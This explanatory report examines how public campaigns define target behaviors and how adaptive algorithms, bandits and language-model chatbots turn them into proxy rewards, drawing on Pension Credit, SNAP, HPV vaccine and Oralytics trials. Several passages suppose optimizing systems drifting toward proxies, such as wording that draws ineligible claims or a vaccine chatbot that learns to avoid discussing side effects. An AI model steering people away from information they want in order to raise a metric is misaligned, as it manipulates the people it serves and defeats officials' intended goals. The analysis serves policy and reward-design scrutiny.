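# Who Sets the Target Behavior When AI Optimizes Public Policy Uptake

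## Public campaigns, behavioral units and systems that learn

Governments and public health bodies run campaigns to get people to take a vaccine, claim a benefit or pay a fine, for example. Each campaign has a target behavior, the specific action that its organizers want specific people to do more or less often. The broader aim is usually to raise policy uptake, which is the share of the intended population who comply with a policy or accept what it offers. Officials have traditionally written one message, sent it to a list and counted the results. Software can now write the messages, time them, vary them from person to person and shift toward whichever version draws the most responses. Somebody has to choose the number that the software tries to improve and decide what counts toward it.

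### From a policy goal to a letter

Pension Credit is a British benefit that tops up the incomes of poorer people over State Pension age. Many eligible people never apply. In October 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Fresh drive to boost Pension Credit take-up* a trial letter urging 2,000 pensioners across England to claim the benefit, which is worth around £4,300 a year on average. Because this was an ordinary mailing, the decisions behind it are easy to follow.

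The policy goal came from ministers. Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, described it as supporting "harder-up pensioners". That goal doesn't require pensioners to do anything. A government could try to pay the money automatically or shorten the form, and the department also plans to simplify applications. By choosing to send a letter, the department turned a goal about incomes into the target behavior of certain pensioners sending in a claim.

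Analysts chose which pensioners the 2025 trial would target by estimating who was most likely to qualify for Pension Credit without claiming it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Invitation to claim letter sent to pensioner households* (2024) reports that earlier letters went to people on Housing Benefit, a rent subsidy. The department estimates that only about one in six of the pensioners who miss out on Pension Credit claim Housing Benefit, so those letters missed most of the people the policy is for. The analysts also found that take-up ranged from 71% of eligible pensioners in the North East of England to 55% in the South West.

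Claims are the quickest measure to count, but a claim can fail. Vahey (2026), in *Pension credit claims drop as dust settles after winter fuel payment U-turn*, used official figures to report that the department cleared 242,440 claims in the year to late February 2026 and made no award on nearly 100,000 of them. A campaign judged on claims would look equally good if it drew in people who were not entitled to the benefit.

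Awards are closer to the goal, and the department publicized that about 56,700 more households received them in the year to July 2025 than in the year before. But pensioners had rushed to claim before the government withdrew the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy, from most of them, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the campaign.

Take-up is the measure that best matches the goal, but the figures arrive very late. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Mail 660,000 Pension Credit Leaflets in Seven Areas* (2026) gave the latest estimate available that October, which covered the financial year ending in 2024. It put take-up at 62% of eligible families, compared with 65% a year earlier, a difference that the Department for Work and Pensions did not consider statistically significant. The department launched its biggest awareness campaign after that year had ended. Measuring take-up also requires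 knowing who is eligible, which is hard to determine. In the earlier trial described in the department's *Pension Credit invitation to claim trial*, 267 households claimed successfully after getting a letter, but the department's refined criteria classed 72 of them as not entitled.

Engineers who build an optimizing system have to give it a reward, a single number for the system to maximize. The Pension Credit letter had no such number. The department said further trials could follow if this one succeeded, but it did not define success. Officials can leave that open because they can compare claims, awards and take-up and argue about them later. Software that adjusts a campaign week by week cannot use a take-up figure that arrives two years later. Whoever configures it will be strongly tempted to use claims, because that data arrives in time. Claims would then serve as a proxy, a measurable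 stand-in for something that is hard or slow to measure, and the choice could easily be mistaken for a technical detail.

The message came last, after the department had run the 2025 trial with the charities Age UK and Independent Age. A year later the department was planning the 660,000 leaflets, which explain how to apply and how relatives can help with a claim.

### Behavioral insights units and the message trial

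Governments turn to specialists for help with the message, and sometimes with the earlier steps. A behavioral insights unit is a team in or near government that applies and tests findings about how people decide. The best known, the Behavioural Insights Team, began inside the UK government in 2010. Its first head, David Halpern, recalled in a talk to Australian officials that the UK's new coalition government had wanted less regulation and hoped to influence choices by other means (*Moving from nudges to evidence-based system change*, 2026). The team summarized its advice as making the desired action easy, attractive, social and timely.

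One of its early projects, in New South Wales, rewrote a notice sent to people with unpaid fines. The original was labeled an enforcement order and left many readers unsure what the state wanted from them. The new version stated plainly that they had a fine to pay. More people paid by the due date, and by Halpern's account thousands kept driving licenses they would otherwise have lost. The target behavior was clear because the law had already set the fine and the date.

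The Behavioural Insights Team is now a global consultancy, and many governments have units of their own. Faisal Naru counted 201 public bodies applying behavioral insights in 2018 and 631 in 2024, according to Algate and Richardson's *Behavioural public policy*. *LOGIC*, a set of good-practice principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, includes a survey of 134 people in the field. Of these, 83% said their unit advised on carrying out policy, 77% said it advised on designing policy, and 72% said it ran experiments. Only 37% said it published its work externally.

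Two-thirds of the respondents rated alignment with political priorities as important to a unit's success over time, and the OECD wants senior leaders to define the work's purpose. Formally, then, the units serve goals that others set. Their influence probably lies in turning those goals into specific actions, measures and wording.

The units' standard tool is the randomized message trial. *Nudges Help Applicants Complete Online Safety Net Enrollments* (Giannella and Kim, 2026) describes one in a US state where over 40% of people who started an online application for SNAP, the federal food benefit, did not complete it. The researchers tested a short text that told applicants they were almost done and gave them a link back to the form. Because they had ethical concerns about never reminding some people, they sent everyone the text but randomly assigned applicants to get it after either one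 day or five. Among 5,978 applicants, 27.3% of the first group finished before the second group got its text, against 1.3% of the second group. Since the groups were random, a gap that large had to come from the text. The second group caught up after getting its reminder.

Effects of that size are rare. Algate and Richardson cite an analysis of 126 trials covering 23 million people, in which the average change was 1.4 percentage points. The applicants Giannella and Kim studied had already done nearly all the work, and many seem to have merely been distracted or thought they had finished.

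The trial counted finished applications, but finishing an application does not guarantee food benefits. In a state that worked with the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a behavioral unit in the US federal government, SNAP applicants must also supply documents and complete an interview. If they miss either step, the state denies them benefits for incomplete information, even though they may be eligible. A reminder could therefore increase finished applications much more than it increases the number of people who receive benefits.

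A larger trial, registered as *Nudging Towards Stability*, tracked several outcomes among 119,882 Massachusetts households with a SNAP renewal or report coming due. Text reminders raised submissions by 2.5 percentage points (3%) and completions by 3 points (5%). They reduced churn, in which households drop out of the program and re-enroll soon after, by 0.6 to 0.8 points (10 to 14%). Churn changed least in points but most in proportion, so an official could make the same texts look weak or impressive by choosing which figure to report.

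### Learning, personalization and generated text

In trials like these, researchers fix the messages and the groups at the start and compare the results at the end. Somebody then decides what to do next. Software changes this process in three ways.

An adaptive campaign changes who gets which message as responses come in. It often uses a bandit algorithm, a rule that divides people among options while balancing learning about each option against using the one that looks best. Applied to the SNAP reminder, such a rule would soon have sent almost everyone the one-day text. Fewer applicants would have received the weaker reminder, which is a real benefit. But officials would have lost the pause at the end of the campaign, when they look at the results and can ask whether finished forms were what they wanted in the first place.

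Personalization means using data about a person to vary the message, its timing or the decision to send it. Governments already do this coarsely when they pick a mailing list or, as UK public bodies do, buy targeted advertising. Giannella and Kim found that their reminder worked better for people applying in Spanish, by 10.6 percentage points, and less well for applications started on a Saturday. Their trial reported these differences for people to read, but a personalizing system would act on them. If it had a limited number of texts, it would send them to the people whose behavior a text changes most, so Saturday applicants might hear from the agency less often without any official having considered the effect on them.

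The last addition is text from language models. An official can read and approve two versions of a letter, but nobody will read ten thousand versions, or every turn of a conversation that a chatbot adapts to each person. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes tools that analyze a user's language during a conversation and adjust their tone and strategy to suit. The team, which itself works on changing behavior, sees gains in this kind of influence but also warns of "major risks concerning who sets the goals".

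### What governments have in use

There is little published evidence of governments doing any of this. For *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for reports from January 2020 to July 2025 on AI tools that public health bodies had used, in settings relevant to high-income countries. They screened 5,400 records, read 155 texts in full and kept eight. Three covered chatbots, two symptom checkers, two software for reviewing research and one forecasting demand for health services. None described a system that chooses campaign messages.

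The most similar systems are chatbots. Maya, on the website of the Texas nutrition program for women, infants and children, helps clients find offices and approved stores. CareCall, in South Korea, phones socially isolated people, draws on earlier conversations and alerts public workers to possible problems. Workers who used it said it helped them reach more people. Some also believed that certain people did not answer because they disliked talking to a chatbot, and staff then had to call back to check they were safe.

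The count of eight is low partly because the reviewers excluded outbreaks, clinical settings, countries outside the high-income group, and tools that had been tested but never used in practice. Those exclusions matter a lot here, because much of the evidence on campaigns that learn comes from research trials and nonprofit programs. The review also covers only public health, which leaves out benefit offices and tax authorities. Harrison and colleagues add that small local teams may be using AI without writing it up. Their figure is best read as a count of what a diligent official could find in the literature, and is only weak evidence of how much AI is in use.

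Government announcements from 2025 and 2026 do not fill the gap. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on the UK government's biggest public test of generative AI, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about government services. The assistant answers people's questions and does not run a campaign. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a tool that scans some two million messages sent by benefit claimants each month. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* limits the benefits agency's AI experiments to settings without access to customer-facing systems.

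Outgoing messages can be simple. Social Security Scotland's *New text message service for clients* (2026) announced texts that warn people of a scheduled phone call, after the agency's research showed that the warning made them more likely to answer. The target behavior is answering the phone, and the announcement mentions no AI. But *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*, an OECD paper, treats better take-up as one of the main opportunities for AI in this field, including AI that notifies people of their eligibility.

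GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes Echo, an app that lets public officers test the wording of a draft announcement before citizens see it. An officer pastes in the text, and AI personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so that the reactions trace back to opinions people had expressed. Echo also reviews pictures. GovTech cites as a warning a British lockdown poster from 2021 that showed women doing the housework and childcare while the only man sat on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

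The team tried Echo on a sample budget announcement, a $2 billion addition to a scheme that helps employers raise low wages over three years. A small-business owner persona objected to cost, regulation and staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of support ended. Better wording might address some of the business owner's objections, but the other persona's question is about the policy itself, so rewording the announcement won't answer it.

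GovTech calls the personas' reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to use them to prepare better focus groups without reducing contact with the public. A test in the United Arab Emirates, which the OECD's *Behavioural science* summarizes, supports this caution. Simulated participants could identify the most effective behavioral messages but often overestimated how much difference the messages would make. Using Echo to generate questions does not change the target. But if a busy agency began choosing drafts by the personas' approval, it would be optimizing for the reactions of simulated citizens, and it could start doing this simply because it is convenient.

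The Pension Credit campaign's target could shift in the same way. Suppose the department gave its next mailing to a system with all three additions. The minister would announce the same goal as before, but an engineer who needed a quick signal might reward the system for claims received within a month. The system might then write mostly to people who respond readily to letters, and its language model might drift toward wording that produces claims from people who will be refused. Each step would change which behavior the campaign increases, and in whom, without anyone having decided to change it. It would then be unclear who had set the target and how anyone would find out that it had changed.

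## What a target behavior is

Officials can notice that a target has shifted only if somebody wrote it down precisely at the start. "Raise vaccination" is too vague, because a campaign could switch from one group of people to another, or from getting people vaccinated to getting them to book appointments, and still fit the description. Researchers who study behavior change have a standard way to make such targets precise.

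### The parts of a behavior

The method grew out of a finding by social psychologists in the mid-twentieth century that people's scores on attitude surveys did not match what they later did. The psychologist Martin Fishbein proposed asking people about a specific action, such as voting for a party, rather than about the party itself. This led to a four-part description of behavior, which assumed that people were acting for themselves. Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019), in *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, added a fifth part, the person who acts, because in health care one person often does something for another.

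In their scheme, the action is a discrete behavior that someone could observe, and the actor is the person who performs it or should. The context is the setting, which can be a place, a stressful moment, or the presence of relatives. The time is when, and over what period, the actor performs the action. The "target" is the person for whom, or with whom, the actor performs it. This term is confusing here because "target behavior" refers to the whole description, not to one person in it.

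*The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) offered a broader method for designing campaigns that also starts from the behavior. According to *Development of a context-sensitive physical activity intervention for persons living with HIV*, designers first define their problem in behavioral terms, then select the behavior most likely to solve it, then specify that behavior in as much detail as they can. They look at what has to change in people's capability, opportunity or motivation only at the fourth step. *Do pharmacy practice standards effectively describe behaviour* lists the details the method calls for: who, what, when, where, how often and with whom. "How often" is the useful addition, because many behaviors only matter if people repeat them.

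Few people follow this advice. Presseau and colleagues cite a review that mostly tested the older four-part scheme on 67 reports of behavior-change programs. In that review, 69% of the reports stated the action clearly, but only five gave all four parts. Time is often omitted. In *Specifying behavioural and strategy components of de-implementation efforts targeting low-value prescribing practices*, a review of attempts to reduce unhelpful prescribing, five of the 11 studies omitted it or left it unclear.

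Suppose a health department wants to "get girls vaccinated against HPV", the human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer. A full version of that target might read: *a parent of a girl aged 12 to 15 who has never had an HPV vaccine takes her to a clinic in their home district for a first dose, once, before the school term ends.*

Nearly every phrase in that sentence leaves somebody out. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a group of Chinese schoolgirls, about 5% of whom lived with grandparents or other guardians because their parents had left to work in another city. For those girls, a message to the "parent" would reach someone who cannot take them to the clinic. "First dose" would let the department declare success even if many girls never came back for a second. "Before the school term ends"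 leaves out anyone waiting for a vaccine that is out of stock.

The choice of actor matters most. Presseau and colleagues use hand-washing in hospitals as an example. Nurses and surgeons can clean their hands only if an administrator has bought the gel and a cleaner has refilled the dispenser. Buying and refilling are separate behaviors, each with its own actor. In most of China, families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. A Chinese-made version costs about $48 a dose, and the imported version that covers nine types of the virus costs $183 and is scarce. A campaign aimed at parents treats them as the actors who need to change, but the actor could as easily be the city government that has not funded the vaccine.

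### Goals, beliefs, intentions, outcomes and welfare

The World Health Organization wants 90% of girls to have had the HPV vaccine by age 15, and wants countries to reach that level by 2030. This is a policy goal, though it is easy to mistake for a target behavior because it counts vaccinated girls. It doesn't specify who has to act. If nurses gave the vaccine at school, parents might only have to sign a consent form, and signing would be the target behavior. If more cities paid for the vaccine, as a growing number in China do, coverage might rise without anyone trying to persuade parents.

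Beliefs can change without behavior changing. In *Bloom* (2025), researchers gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, some with an AI coach and some without. The coach changed people's mindsets and motivation more than their activity. Wearable data showed no clear advantage for the coached group, although a study that small could easily miss a modest one. A campaign against a false rumor is harder to classify, because its whole purpose seems to be correcting a belief. Hou and colleagues asked parents to judge four rumors about the vaccine, and those who had used a chatbot did slightly better. An agency may reasonably want only more accurate beliefs, in which case it has no target behavior in the strict sense. It should say so, because otherwise somebody will later judge the campaign by the number of vaccinations.

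Plans and bookings are hard to classify as intentions or behaviors, because choosing a date is an observable action but is useful only if the person turns up. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) reports on a chatbot that prompted people to choose when and where to get their next COVID-19 shot. In Chaco, a poor province, 3,705 people completed all the chatbot's steps. Within four weeks, 1,882 of the 83,235 people assigned to the chatbot had received a shot. Even if all of those shots went to people who had completed the steps, about half of the people who completed them had not gone.

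A health outcome, such as avoiding cancer, comes years later and depends on much besides the campaign. Being vaccinated is harder to classify because it depends on both the person's actions and the clinic's supply. A mother can ask for the nine-type vaccine, agree to pay for it and then wait half a year or longer because the clinic has none. During that time, the register records no vaccination, even though she has done everything a campaign could encourage her to do. Pension Credit had the same problem, since pensioners control whether they claim but not whether the department makes an award.

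A person's welfare is how well her life goes overall. The vaccine serves most girls' welfare, but a dose counts the same in the register whether the family paid easily or gave up something it needed, and whether or not the girl wanted it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt only with parents and that this may have affected the daughters' autonomy. More vaccinations are good evidence of better protection against HPV, but much weaker evidence that every family is better off for having agreed that month.

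### Three targets for one vaccine

An agency promoting the HPV vaccine could ask parents to get their daughters vaccinated, to book an appointment, or to decide after hearing the risks and benefits. Which parents count as successes depends on the target. A mother who listens carefully and declines meets only the third. One who books an appointment but has to wait six months for it has met the second but not yet the first. A mother who has her daughter vaccinated because the school told her to, without hearing the risks and benefits, has met the first but not the third.

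They also differ in how easily an agency can check them. Official records show who has received a dose. Bookings are harder to count without a unified booking system, which the areas that Hou and colleagues studied lacked. Deciding leaves no record, and it is barely an "action" in Presseau and colleagues' sense because nobody can observe it, so an agency would have to count a proxy. The closest one in the Chinese trial is the share of parents who consulted a health professional about the vaccine, which was 49.1% among those offered the chatbot and 17.6% among the rest. That measure doesn't show whether parents understood the answers they got or felt free to refuse.

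*Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that comes closer to treating the decision as an outcome in its own right. Its designers planned to recruit 875 pairs of parents and adolescents and give an animated HPV adviser to the parent alone, to both, or to neither. They separately measure intention, the adolescent's part in the decision, and vaccination within 16 months. The design also changes the actor, because it treats the adolescent as someone who decides and not just someone a parent brings along.

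More often, a target behavior described as "deciding" still means "accepting". The stated objective of a Hong Kong trial registered as *older peoples preventive care utilization* is to empower "older people's decision making for taking the recommended vaccines". The researchers expect uptake to rise as people become more confident in deciding. They may well be right, but it is not obvious whether they would call the trial a success if people grew more confident and then turned the vaccines down.

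The choice of target would affect a chatbot's conversations. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, a preprint covering 930 hesitant parents in the US, UK and Canada, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that parents whose chats dwelt on safety concerns ended up less inclined to vaccinate. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because worried parents are the ones who raise safety. Software built to maximize vaccinations could still learn from the correlation to steer away from side effects. Yet parents most want to discuss side effects. In the Chinese trial, 89% of the chatbot's users asked about safety. A system that aimed at informed decisions would have to answer those questions fully, even when the answer led a parent not to vaccinate. Whether people are owed full answers is a moral question, separate from what the words of the target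 mean.

### What the HPV trials counted

The published version of that three-country study is Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. The team randomly assigned 1,297 parents to see no message, read their government's HPV materials, or chat with one of two versions of a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination. Parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months.

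Compared with no message, the official materials raised that rating by 0.53 standard deviations (Cohen's d), the chatbot in its default style by 0.48, and a version that gave shorter, more conversational replies by 0.33. In the preprint, the two chatbots' effects were about 10 and 7 points on the 100-point scale. After 45 days, the chatbots' effect on intention had disappeared, while the official materials still had a modest effect. None of the interventions increased the share of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

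Hou and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in China. They studied 2,671 parents from 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province and gave half the classes access to a chatbot for two weeks. Their main outcome was whether a girl had received the vaccine *or had an appointment for it*, and 7.1% of the chatbot group met it, compared with 1.8% of the others. But parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it.

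Most of the 7.1% were appointments. Of the 92 girls counted in the chatbot group, 75 had a booking and 17 had received a dose. In the comparison group, 24 had a booking and one had received a dose. The researchers checked the doses against official records but had to rely on parents' reports for the bookings. They sensibly included bookings because of the long wait for the nine-type vaccine, and they stated the outcome openly. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where some of the team work, still announced the result as *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*. If uptake means doses, it was 1.3% in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the comparison group. That difference also favors the chatbot, but 17 girls against one is a very small number on which to plan a national program.

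The choice of outcome also changed before the trial began in earnest. An early protocol made parents' willingness a joint main outcome because the researchers weren't sure they could get vaccination records. After local health authorities helped them get access, they made willingness a secondary measure. This was an improvement, but it means that whether the trial would have a mixed or a clear main result depended on how easily the researchers could access one database.

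### Why the results differ

A third trial suggests that chatbots can change whether people get vaccinated, not only what they say or whether they book appointments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, recruited 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who had never had the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. By the end of the study, 29.4% of those who got the full chatbot had been vaccinated, against 18.7% in the comparison group. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a picture of the receipt.

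University researchers led these three trials. Brown and colleagues' Argentine study is the one most like a government campaign, since they worked with the province's health ministry and used its phone lists and vaccination records. Their chatbot offered menus and did not generate text. It raised vaccination by 1.56 percentage points from a base of 0.70%, and a one-way reminder raised it by 0.57 points. The four studies were set up quite differently:

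| Trial | Comparison | Contact | Practical help | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | No message, or official materials for at least three minutes | One chat of about the same minimum length | None from the chatbot | Stated likelihood of vaccinating within 12 months; parents' reports of vaccination at 15 and 45 days |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | Usual local promotion | Two weeks' access, with a reminder every four days | Information on clinics and appointments | A dose or a booking within two weeks |
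| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | Standard videos sent by a simpler chatbot | Up to four monthly sessions | Nearby places offering free vaccines, and a prompt to plan | A dose by 12 months after the program |
| Brown and colleagues, COVID-19 | No message, or a one-way reminder | A short exchange of menu choices | Clinic finder, planning prompt, reminder and directions | A dose within four weeks |

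The comparison group explains part of the difference. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the three-country trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). If his team had left out the official materials, they would have reported that both chatbots raised intention. Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot only with existing local promotion. But a demanding comparison can also make the old methods look more effective than they are in practice. Parents in the study had to spend at least three minutes on the official materials, and Guntuku's colleague Neil Sehgal says that hesitant parents outside it might or might not spend that long on a government web page. Wang and colleagues also used a fairly tough comparison, with videos of the same length and the same key facts, and still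 found a gap of almost 11 points.

Length of contact is a doubtful explanation, because people made little use of the chatbots. Chinese parents had two weeks, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, no longer than the chat in the three-country trial. They also received a link every four days, and Hou and colleagues admit that these reminders may have raised interest by themselves. In Hong Kong, people completed an average of only 1.6 of their four sessions. If longer contact helped, it probably did so by reaching people again at a better moment, not through more conversation.

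Practical help looks more promising. The Hong Kong chatbot asked people where they lived, told them which nearby places gave the vaccine free and had them pick a time. Brown and colleagues designed their whole chatbot around practical obstacles and left out people who had never had a COVID-19 shot, reasoning that those people were probably unwilling. They cannot tell which of the chatbot's features were responsible for its effect, but their results fit the view of Alison Buttenheim, a co-author on the three-country trial, that "vaccination is more than a communication problem".

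Who was in the trial may matter just as much. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, so many needed only some encouragement or the address of a clinic. The parents in the three-country preprint began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 28 out of 100. A chatbot could raise that by ten points and still leave most of them unlikely to vaccinate. An identically worded target behavior can therefore require some parents to change their minds and others to find time for an appointment.

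In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) used the same scripted chatbot to promote two vaccines to the same group of South Asian residents of Hong Kong. Right after the program, intention to get each vaccine had risen relative to a comparison group. Three months later, 68.0% of the chatbot group had received the flu vaccine, against 2.0% of the comparison group. This effect is so much larger than in any of the other trials that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. For the COVID-19 vaccine, uptake was 2.3% and 0.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who measured only intention at the end of the program would have expected both vaccines to do well.

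The three-country trial has another mismatch, between the periods it used for intention and behavior. Parents said how likely they were to vaccinate within 12 months, but the researchers last asked about vaccination after 45 days. A parent who planned to raise it at a checkup several months later would count as persuaded but not as having acted. A late surge in vaccination is unlikely in the chatbot groups, because the chatbots' effect on intention faded. Intention stayed higher among parents who read the official materials, so 45 days is too soon to tell whether more of them would vaccinate.

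## How a behavior becomes a number to maximize

Researchers could report several outcomes from each HPV trial, but an optimizing system's choices depend only on what affects its reward. The system takes in data about a person, selects an action, such as sending a text or sending nothing, and then receives a reward for what happened next. Over many rounds, it moves toward the actions that have brought higher rewards. It tries to maximize the expected total R₁ + R₂ + …, where R₁ is the reward after the first decision, R₂ is the reward after the second, and so on.

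Designers often reward a proxy because they can't use the target behavior itself as the number to maximize. The behavior may show up too late, as Pension Credit take-up does, or happen in private, like what a family eats at home. Detecting it may also take a laboratory test, which a program can afford once for a few hundred people but not every day for everyone.

Using a proxy is often reasonable, but the messages that raise the proxy must also raise the behavior. It isn't enough that people who score well on the proxy also tend to do the behavior. Parents who intend to vaccinate are presumably more likely to do so, yet the chatbots in the three-country HPV trial temporarily raised intention without raising vaccination.

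### Opens and enrollments

Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 people to email and two messages to choose between. These invented figures show what would happen if it sent everyone the same one:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People who open it | 12,000 (12%) | 6,000 (6%) |
| Share of openers who enroll | 10% | 30% |
| People who enroll | 1,200 | 1,800 |

A system rewarded for opens would choose message A, and 600 fewer people would enroll. More data wouldn't correct the mistake, because message A does get more opens and the evidence in its favor would only grow.

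Enrollments equal the number of people who open a message multiplied by the share of them who enroll, but a reward for opens depends only on the first factor. Message A gets twice as many opens as message B, but message B's openers enroll at three times the rate, so message B produces more enrollments. Message A would be the right choice if fewer than 20% of message B's openers enrolled. An office that records only opens cannot tell whether that share is above or below 20%.

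In such a pair, one subject line might say "You may be owed money" and the other might name the benefit and the people it is for. The first could attract many curious people who don't qualify. The second would put most of them off and still reach those who can enroll.

Opens are appealing because the office can learn from them quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the messages at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to send each message to about 350 people if it measured opens, or about 6,400 if it measured enrollments. With enrollments, it would also have to wait for people to fill in the forms. A sensible compromise would be to use opens from day to day and follow a few thousand recipients of each message through to enrollment, to check that both measures rank the messages the same way. The office would have to repeat the check whenever it wrote new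 messages, because a new subject line can change who opens the email.

### An app opened within 30 minutes

Designers of real systems make the same choice with less information. The best-documented rewards come from university trials and one nonprofit program, not from government campaigns. LowSalt4Life 2, a University of Michigan trial, tests a phone app meant to get people with high blood pressure to choose low-salt food. The app may send a notification when the phone detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. For some participants, after the first two months, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send it, using data such as the time of day, the weather and whether the person has opened the app in the past week.

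Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, explain why the algorithm couldn't learn from food choices. Asking people what they had bought would burden them, many would not reply, and the replies might not match what they had done. Neither laboratory tests of sodium nor any sensor could show what someone chose in the minutes after a notification. The team therefore gave the algorithm a reward of 1 if the person opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving, and 0 if not. People can use the app to look up low-salt dishes or products. A shorter window would have missed some of those searches, and a longer one would have counted app use unrelated to the visit.

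The proxy can go wrong in both directions. Someone who opens the app, reads it and buys the salty soup anyway earns a 1, while someone who picks the low-salt soup without looking at their phone earns a 0. The second case should be rare early in the trial, when participants have not yet formed the habit, but Gonzalez and colleagues expect it to become more common by the final month if the program works. People who have learned which products to buy may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send them fewer reminders than they need to keep the habit up. It could not distinguish them from people who had given up on the diet, since both groups earn zeros.

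The team accepted this flaw, partly because people tire of notifications and might welcome fewer of them late in the study. It also kept the reward separate from the measure of success. The trial mainly tests whether adding the notifications reduces sodium intake more than the app alone, so a version that led to a lot of app use but no change in diet would fail. The team plans to examine afterward whether app opens were a suitable proxy.

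### Brushing quality minus a cost

Toothbrushing is easier to measure. Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, who also get an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send each person a prompt encouraging them to look after their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out its reward as a formula:

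R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the person's brushing, and C is a cost for burdening them with a prompt. Quality is measured in seconds:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

Here B is how long the person brushed and P is how long they pressed too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 means the algorithm gets no extra reward for getting people to brush longer than three minutes. The team also considered rewarding people for brushing all parts of the mouth evenly, but left this out because the equipment had recorded it in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. Two minutes on the front teeth alone can therefore score as well as two minutes on the whole mouth.

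The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost is:

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > b and Ā > a₁] + ξ₂ × [Ā > a₂]

Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 when it is false. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is roughly the share of recent occasions on which they got a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The team set b at 111 seconds, a₁ at 0.5 and a₂ at 0.8, and planned to set both weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, at 100.

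Suppose someone who has been brushing well scores 120 in a session. If they received prompts on 60% of recent occasions, sending another subtracts 100 and leaves a reward of 20. If they received prompts on 90% of occasions, both conditions hold, so the penalty is 200 and the reward falls to −80. Without a prompt, the reward would have stayed at 120. In the first case, a prompt would be worth sending only if it added more than 100 seconds of good brushing, most of a recommended session. A penalty that large is close to a ban on prompting good brushers more than about half the time.

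A simple bandit algorithm considers only the result of the current decision, so it needs the cost to account for the possibility that too many prompts today will lead people to disregard them next week. Trella and colleagues describe the cost as a crude proxy for that future loss. The cost therefore penalizes annoying people only because annoyance is expected to reduce their brushing later. A public agency might think that pestering people is bad even when they keep brushing. It would then need a larger cost, but it could not determine how much larger from brushing data.

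The team chose the weights by simulation. They built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people, none of whom had received prompts, and tested many pairs of weights. Removing the cost gave the worst results in every version, but the simulated users became less responsive under exactly the two conditions that trigger it. Although the simulation could help the team choose the size of the weights, it couldn't show that real people get tired of prompts under those conditions.

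### What Oralytics has found so far

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what the algorithm learned from 72 of them. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helped people who were brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who were already brushing well, had received several prompts and had opened the app. Morning prompts seemed to help some poor brushers too, but chance could easily have produced a pattern that strong.

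These findings concern what the algorithm learned about its reward, not how much people's brushing improved. The team does not appear to have published its planned main analysis of that improvement. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the analysis will use brushing quality, Q, instead of the full reward, R. Because R includes a penalty based on the designers' guess about annoyance, using Q keeps a wrong guess from distorting the measurement of how well people brushed.

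The trial also showed that a well-defined reward can carry little information about the effects of an algorithm's own actions. The app sent prompts at the times participants had said they usually brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The sensors recorded this brushing correctly, but the prompt could not have caused it.

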